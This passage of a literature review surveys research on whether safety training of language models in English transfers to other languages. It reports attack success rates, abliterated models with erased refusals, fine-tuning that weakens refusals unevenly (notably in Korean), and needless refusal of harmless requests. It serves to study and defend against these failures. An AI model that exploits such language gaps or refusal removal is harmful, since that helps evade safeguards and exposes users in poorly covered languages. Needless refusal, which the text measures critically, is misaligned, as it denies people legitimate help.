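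The weakness of Latvian is more likely due to the amount of Latvian text in pretraining than to poor safety data. A model that represents Latvian poorly may learn things from Latvian examples that apply to little else. A researcher on the team also checked the quality of the safety data by reading machine translations of 100 examples per language, and judged only 63 of the supposedly harmful Latvian answers to be dangerous, compared with 93 of the English ones. A pair teaches little about harm if its rejected answer is harmless. But the French data also scored 63 and the German data 57, and these were the second and third best sources.

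Krasnodębska and colleagues also report better transfer between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese, but other pairs in their results do not follow this pattern. The Latvian-trained model did worse in Lithuanian (18.0%), Latvian's closest living relative, than in French (12.3%). The Italian-trained model did worse in Spanish (12.4%) than the models trained on Polish, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian.

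Work on other tasks suggests that training in a well-resourced language matters more than training in English. *CREST* (2025) describes guards that were each trained on one Indian language and tested on 15. The Hindi-trained guard transferred best. On Sindhi, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms, was 86.1 out of 100, slightly above the 85.6 of a guard trained on Sindhi. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on reasoning problems in one language at a time. Much of the improvement carried over to other languages, but English was often not the best source. Bengali was the best source for Chinese in two of the Qwen3 models. Swahili, like Latvian in RefusEU, was a poor source for other languages.

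These results count against the strongest version of the overfitting hypothesis, that a model trained to refuse in English learns nothing about refusing in Czech. However, the single-language runs were done only on the 8B model, and refusal transferred much less well from English to Slovak and Slovenian in the 70B model.

### Safe answers in the wrong language

A model with a low attack success rate can still fail to reply in the user's language. Before retraining, the abliterated 8B model replied in the language of the request about 91% of the time. After English-only training, it did so about 68% of the time. The share fell from 88% to 45% in German, from 82% to 41% in Czech and from 74% to 23% in Slovak, but stayed above 99% in Spanish and Portuguese. The retrained model would usually not give a Slovak user harmful answers, but it would seldom reply in Slovak. GPT-OSS-20B has a similar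 problem because it uses a stock English refusal.

The balanced mix lowered consistency just as far, to about 68%, which suggests that the English examples were not to blame. The drop was largest for French. The abliterated model had answered 98% of French requests in French, but after training on a mix with 2,889 French examples, it did so only 22% of the time. The model trained on German alone answered 17% of German requests in German.

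DPO itself may be partly responsible. In each pair, the refusal and the harmful answer are in the same language, so the comparison doesn't train the model to prefer one language over another. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so training can lower it by making both answers less likely, as long as the harmful one falls further. The lost probability can then go to a third answer, such as a refusal in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues report the share of answers in the right language, but not which language the other answers were in. English is the obvious candidate. All 12 single-language models answered English requests in English at least 99.8% of the time.

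Some of the low attack success rates could also be due to models switching out of the user's language. Among the larger Western European languages, the models trained on Italian and Portuguese kept to the user's language best and were also the least safe in other languages. The French- and German-trained models switched far more often and were safer. The Lithuanian-trained model was an exception, since it switched often but had poor safety.

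A rough calculation suggests that the English-trained 8B model also became much safer when it stayed in the user's language. It answered 43.7% of the Slovenian requests in Slovenian, and 2.1% of all its answers to Slovenian requests were harmful. Even if all the harmful answers were in Slovenian, they made up less than 5% of the Slovenian answers, while the abliterated model had given harmful answers to 58% of the requests. For Slovak, the same calculation gives at most about 16%, compared with 62% for the abliterated model. However, the English-trained model may have switched languages on exactly those requests that it would otherwise have answered harmfully.

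After English-only training, the 70B model almost always answered in the language of the request, and it had the higher attack success rates in Slovak and Slovenian. A small model with weak Slovenian may fall back on English, where it refuses well, while a larger model is fluent enough to answer the request in Slovenian. If so, the English-specific part of refusal is easier to see in a model that is fluent in other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues similarly conclude that forcing a small model to keep to the user's language can make it less safe.

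### Old refusals and missing harmless requests

The abliterated models had already learned to refuse from Meta's data in several languages. Erasing one direction may leave much of that learning in place, and its effect varied by language. The abliterated 8B model gave harmful answers to 74.7% of the English requests but only 26.2% of the German ones. The English examples might therefore have restored refusals that Meta had taught earlier, and a model without that earlier training might have learned to refuse only in English. This could also explain why English was the best source, if most of Meta's safety data were in English.

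The English examples made the 8B model much safer in Latvian and Slovenian than Meta's original, which gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests in each language. Restoration therefore cannot be the full explanation.

The English data may have had this effect by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The preferred answer in every RefusEU example is a refusal, and the data contain no harmless requests with ordinary answers, so a model that refused every request would fit them perfectly. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. The low rates in all 12 languages therefore show that a tendency to refuse carried over from English, but not that the model can tell harmful from harmless requests in Latvian.

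The team's tests of general ability do not show whether the models needlessly refuse harmless requests. Scores on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely changed, but multiple-choice questions seldom prompt refusals. The team also gave the models 50 harmless writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, and had another model grade the results from 1 to 5. In the low-resource languages, the 8B model's mean score for correctness fell from 2.05 to 1.14 after English-only training and to 1.71 after balanced training. Needless refusals would lower the score, but so would garbled text or answers in the wrong language. Some of the printed grades may also be wrong. For the mix without English, the paper gives identical scores for fluency and correctness in all six high-resource languages, which looks like a copying error.

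### Shen and colleagues: safety training from a pretrained model

An older experiment by Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, avoids the problem of earlier refusals by starting from the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training. They machine-translated HH-RLHF, an English dataset of human preferences between answers, into nine other languages. Five of the ten languages were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh, a form of Mongolian).

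Fine-tuning the model on safety data in one high-resource language made it safer only in high-resource languages. Fine-tuning on one low-resource language did not make it safer in either group. In RefusEU, by contrast, even Latvian examples more than halved harmful answers in English.

Training on all ten languages at once did not close the gap either. Shen and colleagues measured a harmful rate, the share of answers that were harmful rather than proper refusals, excluding irrelevant answers. The pretrained model's rate was almost the same in high-resource languages (77.4%) and low-resource ones (80.4%). Supervised fine-tuning on the translated data lowered the rates to 57.4% and 70.6%, but a further round of RLHF raised them to 66.0% and 78.0%.

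RLHF failed partly because the reward model was unreliable in low-resource languages. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, so a model trained on its scores in Hausa or Igbo gets feedback no better than chance. This looks more like a failure to recognise harm than a refusal rule tied to English.

Because the safety data were balanced across languages, Shen and colleagues rule out imbalance in those data as the cause and blame the shortage of low-resource text in pretraining. They tested this with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on multilingual text. After the same fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rates were 55.0% for high-resource languages and 68.2% for low-resource ones. Both are 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's, so the gap between the groups did not change. The extra text made the model slightly safer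 in both groups, but this result does not show that pretraining causes the gap.

Translation quality is another possible cause. A fairly small model, NLLB-1.3B, translated the training data and test prompts, then translated the answers back into English for grading. If the Kamba translations were poor, the model under study was trained on bad examples as well as in a language it could barely use. The harmful rates are also based on a minority of answers, since only 33.0% of the pretrained model's answers in high-resource languages, and 24.8% in low-resource ones, were relevant to the request. In RefusEU, models wrote the questions directly in each language, and Latvian has far better tools than Kamba. These differences, along with RefusEU's newer models and their earlier safety training, may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

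### Li and colleagues: less toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found strong transfer from English for a different safety task. Their models had to continue a piece of text without becoming insulting, obscene or threatening, rather than refuse requests. Training again used DPO, with 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic continuation to reject and a clean one to prefer.

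The models continued provocative prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt, and Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, rated the toxicity of the continuations. The share of prompts with at least one continuation above a set toxicity threshold fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, from 45.6% to 6.3% for BLOOM 1.7B, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all improved less than the two small ones. Li and colleagues think this is because they updated under 2% of the parameters in the larger models but all of them in the small ones. The continuations also became somewhat less fluent.

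To find out why training in English also reduced toxicity in other languages, the researchers looked at single neurons in mGPT, units that respond to a certain pattern in the text and then make certain next tokens more likely. Using English data, they identified 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic tokens. Several did so in many languages. One, for example, raised the probability of words for sex in English, Spanish, Italian and Russian. When the researchers manually reduced the activity of these 36 neurons, the average toxicity score over the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO with English examples also lowered their activity in every language, because the languages share these neurons.

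Transfer was still uneven, and Li and colleagues could partly predict it. For 200 toxic prompts in each language, they checked how often the English prompt with the most similar internal representation was the correct translation. This retrieval accuracy, which is high when the model represents the two languages alike, had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity across languages. Spanish, Dutch, Swedish and other Western European languages had high accuracy and large drops, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest drops and the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Training in English thus carried over best to languages the model already represented much like English, as one would expect if updates spread through shared representations.

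### Why toxicity may transfer better than refusal

Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier findings that refusal of malicious instructions transfers weakly across languages. Avoiding toxic text is a different task, because the model only has to make certain words and ideas less likely. Any clean continuation counts as a success, even one that changes the subject. For example, after training, mGPT continued a hateful Spanish prompt with what reads like a fragment of a news report.

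To refuse properly, a model has to recognise what a request is for and then decline it. One Slovenian question in RefusEU asks how to fill in a false insurance claim. Neither the question nor a helpful answer needs offensive words, so suppressing toxic words would not stop the model from answering. It has to understand Slovenian well enough to notice the fraud. How well a model understands the language of a request should therefore matter more for refusal than for avoiding toxicity.

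The contrast may be smaller than the 2024 studies suggest, because they also tested different languages. Perspective API does not cover low-resource languages, so Li and colleagues could not test Hausa or Igbo, where Shen and colleagues found the least improvement. RefusEU ran both kinds of test on the same 8B models, and English-only training worked well on each. It lowered harmful answers to requests from 59.4% to 2.5%. On RTP-LX, the toxic prompts Li and colleagues had used, it lowered harmful outputs from 18.1% to 1.0%, the lowest of the four mixes. Krasnodębska and colleagues give no toxicity results for the 70B model, whose refusals transferred less well.

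### Teaching written rules

All these experiments teach by example and leave the model to infer the rule. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the text of the safety policy and how to reason about it before answering. OpenAI first fine-tuned a reasoning model on examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant policy, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the policy. A model that reasons from a written rule might apply it to a Latvian request without having seen a Latvian example, as long as it understands the request.

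OpenAI's announcement gives a suggestive example in which a user sends the model o1 a request in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along. The user asks for payment methods that would hide a pornographic website from the police. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, consults the policy and refuses. OpenAI also reports that the training generalised well to safety scenarios unlike those in the training data. But the announcement has no results by language and does not describe a model trained on English safety data alone, so it provides no direct evidence on whether safety training in English transfers to other languages.

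Reasoning could also add a new way to overfit. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a post from an organisation that teaches AI safety, points out that reasoning models learn to reason in the language of the prompt. If all the safety reasoning in training is in English, a model given a Latvian prompt must carry out in Latvian a procedure it has practised only in English. BlueDot recommends translating the reasoning along with the prompts, which would expose the model to the same safety argument in several languages. It presents this as an interpretation consistent with its results, not a proof.

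## Adding other languages to the safety data

The 70B model of Krasnodębska and colleagues was still unsafe in Slovenian after English-only training. Training on a balanced mix of 12 languages fixed this, but the mix had twelve times as many examples. A developer who wants to close the gap needs to know how many languages to add and how much data each one needs. The larger experiments give only part of the answer, because they change the number of languages and the amount of data together.

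### Safety training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues, who also tested released models, ran the broadest of these experiments. Starting from 2,000 harmful English prompts in WildGuardMix, they generated training requests in 44 languages, using the same slot-and-translation method as in their tests. Refusals of harmful requests made up 10.5% of the training signal, answers to harmless requests 16%, and general instruction data the remaining 73.5%. Because the data includes answers to harmless requests, a model cannot fit it by refusing every request in a language such as Latvian.

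The team first ran supervised fine-tuning on this mix and then DPO on the model's own answers. For DPO, the model answered each safety prompt several times and another model labelled the answers. A harmful prompt produced a training pair only if the model refused in some answers and complied in others, which seldom happened after fine-tuning. For Apertus-8B, only 5,088 of the 58,272 pairs concern harmful prompts. The other 53,184 favour a helpful answer over a needless refusal, so this stage mostly teaches the model to refuse less.

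The table gives averages over the 60 languages of the HarmBench test, in percent.

| Model | Harmful answers: before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Harmless refused: before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
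| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

Both Apertus models became safer and less prone to needless refusals. Llama became much safer with almost no increase in needless refusals. Olmo's rate of harmful answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%.

Almost all of Olmo's change happened outside English. In English, its rate of harmful answers fell from 1.3% to 0.3%, and its rate of needless refusals fell from 10.3% to 10.1%. Olmo used to refuse harmless requests more often in English than in other languages, but now does so about half as often.

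The training seems to have lowered Olmo's threshold for refusing more than it improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In signal detection theory, d′ estimates this ability as the distance between the refusal scores of harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations, assuming that both follow a bell curve. If every request without a harmful answer counts as refused, Olmo's d′ on HarmBench is 2.7 both before and after the training, while Llama's rises from 2.7 to 3.7 and Apertus-8B's from 2.5 to 3.7. These estimates are rough because they use averages over 60 languages, and on the WildGuardMix test Olmo's d′ improves from 2.9 to 3.5.

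The over-refusal figures may also be somewhat too high. When the team regraded a sample of answers from Apertus-8B and Llama, most of the over-refusals added by fine-tuning were partial or hedged answers rather than outright refusals. The sample did not include Olmo.

Every run used safety data in the same 44 languages, so there is no English-only control. Olmo's original training is a partial substitute, because its safety data already included WildGuardMix in English. The new data comes from prompts in the same collection, and Olmo's behaviour in English hardly changed. This suggests that the added languages mattered more than any new kinds of harm in the data, but a run with the same number of new English examples would test this better.

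The team also fine-tuned the pretrained version of Apertus-8B, before its developer's safety training. This model initially gave harmful answers to 15.6% of English requests and 14.2% of requests across all languages. Fine-tuning on data in 44 languages reduced these rates to 3.8% and 3.3%, with no gap in harmful answers between English and other languages. There was a small gap in over-refusal, as the model refused 9.0% of harmless requests in English and 13.5% in other languages.

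Apertus trained on all 2.26 million examples, about 208,000 of them refusals. Llama and Olmo trained on a sample of 400,000 with the same proportions, which included roughly 40,000 refusals, or fewer than 1,000 per language on average. Llama still reached 2.0%, so a thousand refusals per language may be enough for a model like Llama, which Meta had already safety-trained in several languages.

### Languages left out of the training

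Sixteen of the 60 test languages do not appear in the training data. Neuwinger and colleagues compared attack success in these held-out languages with attack success in the 43 trained languages other than English, before training and after both stages.

| Model | Trained languages: before | After | Held-out languages: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
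| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

A developer evidently does not need examples in every language, because the held-out languages improved almost as much as the trained ones. Some held-out languages have close relatives in the training data, such as Bosnian, which is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. But Llama's rate also fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque, which has no known relatives, and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian.

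In Apertus-8B, safety training carried over less well to Hausa and Zulu than to the other 14 held-out languages. Attack success fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, while the other 14 ended at an average of 1.4%. Yoruba, Swahili and Amharic, which were in the safety data, all ended below 1.5%, although Yoruba had started at 26.7% and Amharic at 31.8%. Safety examples in the language itself seem to matter most for languages with little pretraining text.

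Amharic went the other way in Olmo, rising from 5.8% to 23.1% even though it was one of the training languages. This figure may be based on very few answers, because the team excluded garbled outputs from the scores, and at least one language in Olmo's average has fewer than 30 scored answers.

The comparison also covers only harmful requests, so a model that had become more likely to refuse any request would show the same pattern. Neuwinger and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, to test a public version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on RefusEU. The model gave almost no harmful answers in Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, none of which is in RefusEU. But RefusEU has no harmless requests either, so the model may have learned to refuse requests in general.

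The results for Hausa and Zulu suggest that a developer who can cover only some languages would do better to add ones the model knows poorly than another large European one. *Rethinking what Matters* (2025) found something similar on a different task. It retrained encoders, models that turn text into representations but do not write answers, to give a sentence and its translations similar representations. Training on a diverse subset of languages generalised well to unseen ones, and including low-resource languages was important. It is not yet known whether the same holds for refusals.

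### Training only the parts that languages share

Transfer to held-out languages is easier to understand if the model uses the same parts to refuse in several languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts and then trained only those.

For each language, the researchers ran the model on 802 attack prompts paired with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests paired with answers. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the refusals by combining its activity with the effect of a small change in that activity. They kept the top 3% of neurons in each layer, except those also in the top 3% for ordinary answers.

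Next they linked neurons in neighbouring layers into what they call safety pathways. A pair of neurons counted as linked if both tended to be active together on harmful prompts, and more so than on ordinary ones. A pair also counted if resetting the first neuron to its average activity on ordinary prompts changed the second more than resetting random neurons did. The shared pathways are the links found for both English and another language.

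Resetting the shared pathways made both models refuse less often. On AdvBench-x, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, the attack success rate rose from 32.5% to 91.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 31.4% to 52.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the team instead reset an equal number of random pathways in Qwen3-8B, the rate was 32.3%. Refusals in other languages therefore depend partly on the same neurons as English refusals.

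The team translated harmful English requests and their safe answers into other languages. In training, they updated only the parameters on the English pathways, which make up less than 1% of the model. To see whether the translations were needed, they also trained on the English examples alone. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Test | English only | English and translations |
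|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 23.39 | 8.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 5.88 | 1.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | 3.87 | 2.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench-x | 1.16 | 0.19 |

Translations helped in all four cases, and most for Qwen3-8B on MultiJail. But Miao and colleagues do not say that the two runs used the same number of examples, and adding translations normally means adding data. It is also unclear how much English training alone changed Qwen3-8B's rate on MultiJail, because they report the untrained model's rate as 15.2% in one table and 28.1% in another, whose average includes two more languages.

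Which parameters were updated mattered a great deal for Qwen3-8B. Updating the whole model left it at 24.5% on MultiJail, and updating random pathways left it at 26.9%. It mattered less for Gemma-2-9B, where LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices added to the model, did just as well on MultiJail, at 2.5%.

The team also removed one language at a time from Gemma's training data and tested the model in that language. Across five languages, the average rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% before training to 3.9% after. Bengali had the highest rate after training, falling from 13.0% to 7.3%, while Nepali fell from 13.7% to 2.9%.

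Over-refusal is harder to judge. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, needless refusals fell slightly in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B. XSTest is in English, so it would miss an increase like Olmo's, which occurred only in other languages. The multilingual check used only multiple-choice questions, which are a weak test of over-refusal.

### Transfer without answers in each language

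Translating a request takes less work than producing a good refusal in every language. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore used answers only in English. They needed only translated requests in the other languages, which they used to make the model represent all versions of a request similarly.

The method takes a request in *m* languages and reads the model's internal state at the last token of each version. A small trainable layer converts each state into a vector, which the method scales to length 1. Placed side by side, the *m* vectors form a matrix, whose singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₘ measure how strongly the vectors extend along each of *m* perpendicular directions. If all the vectors lie along one line, s₁ is as large as it can be and the rest are zero. The consistency loss rewards this:

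consistency loss = −log( exp(s₁/τ) / [ exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(sₘ/τ) ] )

The constant τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences between the singular values. With two languages and τ = 1, perpendicular vectors give singular values of 1 and 1 and a loss of 0.69. Identical vectors give 1.41 and 0 and a loss of 0.22. Training minimises this loss, averaged over requests, together with the usual safety loss on English examples:

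total loss = English safety loss + λ · consistency loss

The weight λ sets the balance. Once the representations are alike, refusals learned in English should carry over to Swahili.

Bu and colleagues tested this with DPO as the safety loss and ten languages in the consistency loss. The table shows the percentage of safe answers from Qwen2.5-7B on held-out prompts.

| Language | Original model | English DPO | English DPO with consistency loss |
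|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Chinese | 96.1 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 |
| Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 |
| Mean of ten languages | 59.6 | 66.4 | 95.9 |

English DPO alone barely improved safety in Swahili, but adding the consistency loss brought Swahili close to English without using any Swahili answers. Gemma-2-9B's mean score stayed near 82% after English DPO and rose to 96.8% with the consistency loss. The method also helped in five languages that the consistency loss didn't cover. In those languages, the attack success rate for Qwen fell from 8.1% to 3.6% with English DPO alone and to 0.5% with the consistency loss added.

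English training also transferred less in larger models. DPO on English raised the mean across ten languages by 16 points in the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5, 10 in the 3B and 7 in the 7B. In Swahili, the smallest model's share of safe answers rose from 17.2% to 40.6%, while the largest model's hardly changed. This matches the difference between the 8B and 70B models trained on RefusEU. Bu and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely more on representations common to all languages, while larger models develop separate representations for each language.

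The comparison does not hold the amount of data constant. English DPO used about 590,000 tokens, and adding the consistency loss raised the total to about 1.8 million. But the additional tokens contain no new examples of refusals, so extra safety answers cannot explain the gain.

A more serious doubt is whether the models also refuse harmless requests. The consistency loss pulls together the vectors for translations of one request but doesn't keep different requests apart. It would be just as low if every request, harmful or harmless, had the same vector. Only the English safety loss works against this, and the main results include no over-refusal rate. The models did keep their general knowledge. On a multilingual multiple-choice test, Qwen's score fell slightly from 55.2 to 52.7 and Gemma's rose from 49.3 to 54.6. Applying the loss in a middle layer instead of the last one preserved more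 of Qwen's multilingual ability but reduced the safety gain.

An earlier method transfers preferences instead of representations. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from the reward gap, which measures how strongly the model prefers a safe answer to a harmful one. They train the model to make this gap in other languages match the gap in English. Later tests disagree on how well it works:

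- Miao and colleagues found that it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on MultiJail from 34.9% to 6.2%.
- In the tests by Bu and colleagues, it left Qwen2.5-7B with only 4.4% safe answers in Swahili.
- A public Llama model trained with it did slightly worse than the original on MultiJail when Neuwinger and colleagues tested both (3.9% against 3.3%).

Part of the disagreement comes from the grading. Miao and colleagues report an attack success rate of 14.6% for the original Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail's English prompts, while Neuwinger and colleagues report 1.6%. The two teams used different models as judges, so only comparisons within one paper are reliable.

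*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* also uses no outside answers. Its training uses only the requests in XSafety, a set of 2,800 safety prompts that translators and proofreaders prepared in ten languages.

### When refusals from a stronger model make things worse

Another way to get answers in many languages is to have a safer model write them. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 XSafety prompts to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three smaller models on its answers. On MultiJail, o1-mini gave harmful answers only 3.1% of the time, but none of the smaller models became safer, as the table of attack success rates shows.

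| Model | Before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Llama's increase was within the variation between runs, but the other two were not. The researchers attributed much of the increase to what they call boundary answers, in which o1-mini carefully discussed a sensitive subject, such as controversial history, instead of declining. Another model classified 33% of the data as boundary answers and 57% as simple refusals. A small model may learn from boundary answers to engage with such requests without learning where o1-mini stops.

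Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before. But it also cut the data by over 40%, and less training may by itself do less to weaken a model's existing refusals. Removing the same number of answers at random would distinguish between the two explanations. The main results also omit over-refusal, which training only on short refusals could well increase.

More training can expose new failures in languages outside the training data. Before fine-tuning, 87% of Qwen3-8B's answers in Swahili were irrelevant or unintelligible. Fine-tuning lowered this share by about ten points and raised the share of harmful answers by about the same amount. The model had become more coherent in Swahili without learning to refuse in it. Something similar may have happened to Olmo in Amharic.

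The quality of translated data can matter more than the quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project by Paul and co-workers (2025) in which 40,000 filtered preference examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones, though that result concerns alignment in general, not only refusals. For reasoning models, it also matters which parts of the data are translated. In the small experiment that BlueDot published, training on safety data with translated reasoning worked better than training on English-only data, often even on English tests.

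### The share of safety data, and the cost in mathematics

Studies have also varied the share of safety examples in the whole training mix, and *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) was an early one. Neuwinger and colleagues trained the pretrained Apertus-8B on the same safety examples with and without the general instruction data, so the total amount of data differed between the two runs. After supervised fine-tuning, attack success was almost identical, at 3.3% with the general data and 3.0% without.

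Without the general data, the model scored 46.8 instead of 67.8 on a test of following instructions, and it refused 38.7% of a set of harmless English requests about computer security instead of 4.6%. DPO lowered the refusal rate further, from 4.6% to 2.4%. General data thus seems to add little to safety itself, but it keeps the model useful and limits needless refusals.

Math scores fell in most of these experiments. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in English, the 44-language training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 84.0 to 68.5, Apertus-8B's from 63.3 to 51.4 and Olmo's from 83.0 to 76.2. The safety examples may not be the main cause. When the team fine-tuned pretrained models on safety data alone, Olmo's score rose from 75.4 to 80.8 and Llama's stayed at 56, though Apertus's fell from 49.9 to 44.7. The general instruction data in the mix may have been weaker than what the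 developers had used and may have overwritten some of their training. The team also suspects the quality of this data.

The distillation study used no general data, so such data cannot explain why its three models lost between 5 and 8 points on GSM8K. Removing the boundary answers did not restore those points. Updating fewer parameters may help more. Miao and colleagues changed less than 1% of each model's parameters and found no loss on a multilingual version of the same problems. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 40.7 before training and 40.9 after.

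## Whether later fine-tuning weakens safety unevenly across languages

Businesses often fine-tune a released model on their own data, such as customer-service conversations. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that this can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless, though less than harmful data does. Researchers can therefore fine-tune a model on harmless data to test how firmly its refusals hold in each language.

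Suppose again that a model refuses any request with a refusal score above 5, and that harmful requests score 8 in English and 6 in Korean, so it refuses both. If fine-tuning lowers every score by two points, the English requests still score 6, but the Korean ones fall to 4 and the model answers them. Safety training done mostly in English could leave scores in other languages this close to the threshold, and refusal would then fail in those languages first. But the Korean scores could also be low because the model is poor at recognizing harm in Korean, so an uneven loss would show that refusal is more brittle in one language without showing why.

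### A small model after harmless fine-tuning

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested this on Tiny Aya Global, Cohere's multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese, for a total of 1,800 examples. They repeated the training with three random seeds to measure how much the results varied by chance. They registered their main predictions in advance, but they already knew the result of the first run.

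The team then sent the models 291 harmful MultiJail requests in four languages, including Swahili, which was not in the fine-tuning data. The table counts an answer as flagged if Qwen3Guard, a guard model, labelled it unsafe or controversial. The last two columns use about 250 harmless XSTest requests per language. Rates are in percent and changes in percentage points.

| Language | Flagged, harmful requests: before | Change | Refused, harmful requests: before | Change | Flagged, harmless requests: before | Change |
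|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9 | +0.9 | 71.1 | −5.3 | 1.6 | +3.7 |
| Korean | 5.2 | +12.7 | 59.8 | −10.3 | 5.6 | +5.5 |
| Chinese | 8.6 | +4.4 | 66.3 | −8.1 | 4.8 | +7.5 |
| Swahili | 6.2 | +0.3 | 50.9 | −9.3 | 10.4 | +2.5 |

After fine-tuning, the share of flagged answers to harmful Korean requests rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, while the small change in English could be due to chance. Korean had the lowest flagged rate of the four languages before fine-tuning, so a survey of the kind done on released models would not have singled it out as a risk.

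Poor Korean training data cannot be the whole explanation, although 7 of the 30 Korean examples the team checked were faulty. When the team replaced all the Korean examples with English and Chinese ones, the flagged rate in Korean still rose to about 18%. Using 600 English examples alone raised the Korean rate by 8 points, far more than it raised the English rate.

In Swahili, refusals fell by 9.3 points but flagged answers hardly increased. The model may have replaced refusals with harmless or useless answers, or the guard may have missed harm in Swahili. The team took the Swahili answers that the guard had not flagged, translated them into English, and had the guard judge them again. After this second check, the flagged rate was 17.9% for the model before fine-tuning and between 25% and 29% after it. Nobody checked the translations, but the results suggest that the guard had missed some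 of the increase in harmful answers.

Among the four languages, safety weakened most in Korean only on MultiJail. On 200 harmful XSTest requests, flagged answers rose by 11.8 points in Chinese, 10.5 in Korean and 1.8 in English. The team also ran MultiJail in six more languages, and the increases in flagged answers in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese were too close to Korean's to distinguish. The more consistent finding is that safety weakened less in English than in most other languages. But English refusals also fell, and in a single run with half as much training, the flagged rate in English rose by 4.8 points.

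The flagged rate in Korean may have risen simply because the model became worse at Korean. When another model scored its answers to ordinary tasks from 1 to 7, the mean fell by 0.59 in Korean but only 0.24 in English. The team also tested whether any disturbance to the parameters would have the same effect, but random changes as large as those from fine-tuning did not raise the flagged rate. Fine-tuning on news summaries also raised the Korean flagged rate, by 4.5 points, even though the summaries improved. General task scores fell in that experiment as well, so a loss of general ability may still contribute.

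Fine-tuning moved the model's internal representations of Korean and English requests almost equally far along the refusal direction, but many more Korean answers became unsafe. This fits the thin-margin explanation, since the same shift may have been enough to take Korean requests below the refusal threshold but not English ones. Nikkumbh and colleagues caution that this does not establish a mechanism.

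### How far people agree with the guard

All these rates depend on the guard, so the team had three native Korean speakers from outside the team read Korean answers without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model. Each found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning. Their estimates of the increase were 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, or about 40% to 75% of the 14.1 points the guard measured for the same run.

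An earlier reader, one of the researchers, did not find a clear increase in unsafe answers. In the larger of two Tiny Aya samples, this reader marked 5 of 145 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 11 of 145 after. That is also an increase, but it could be due to chance.

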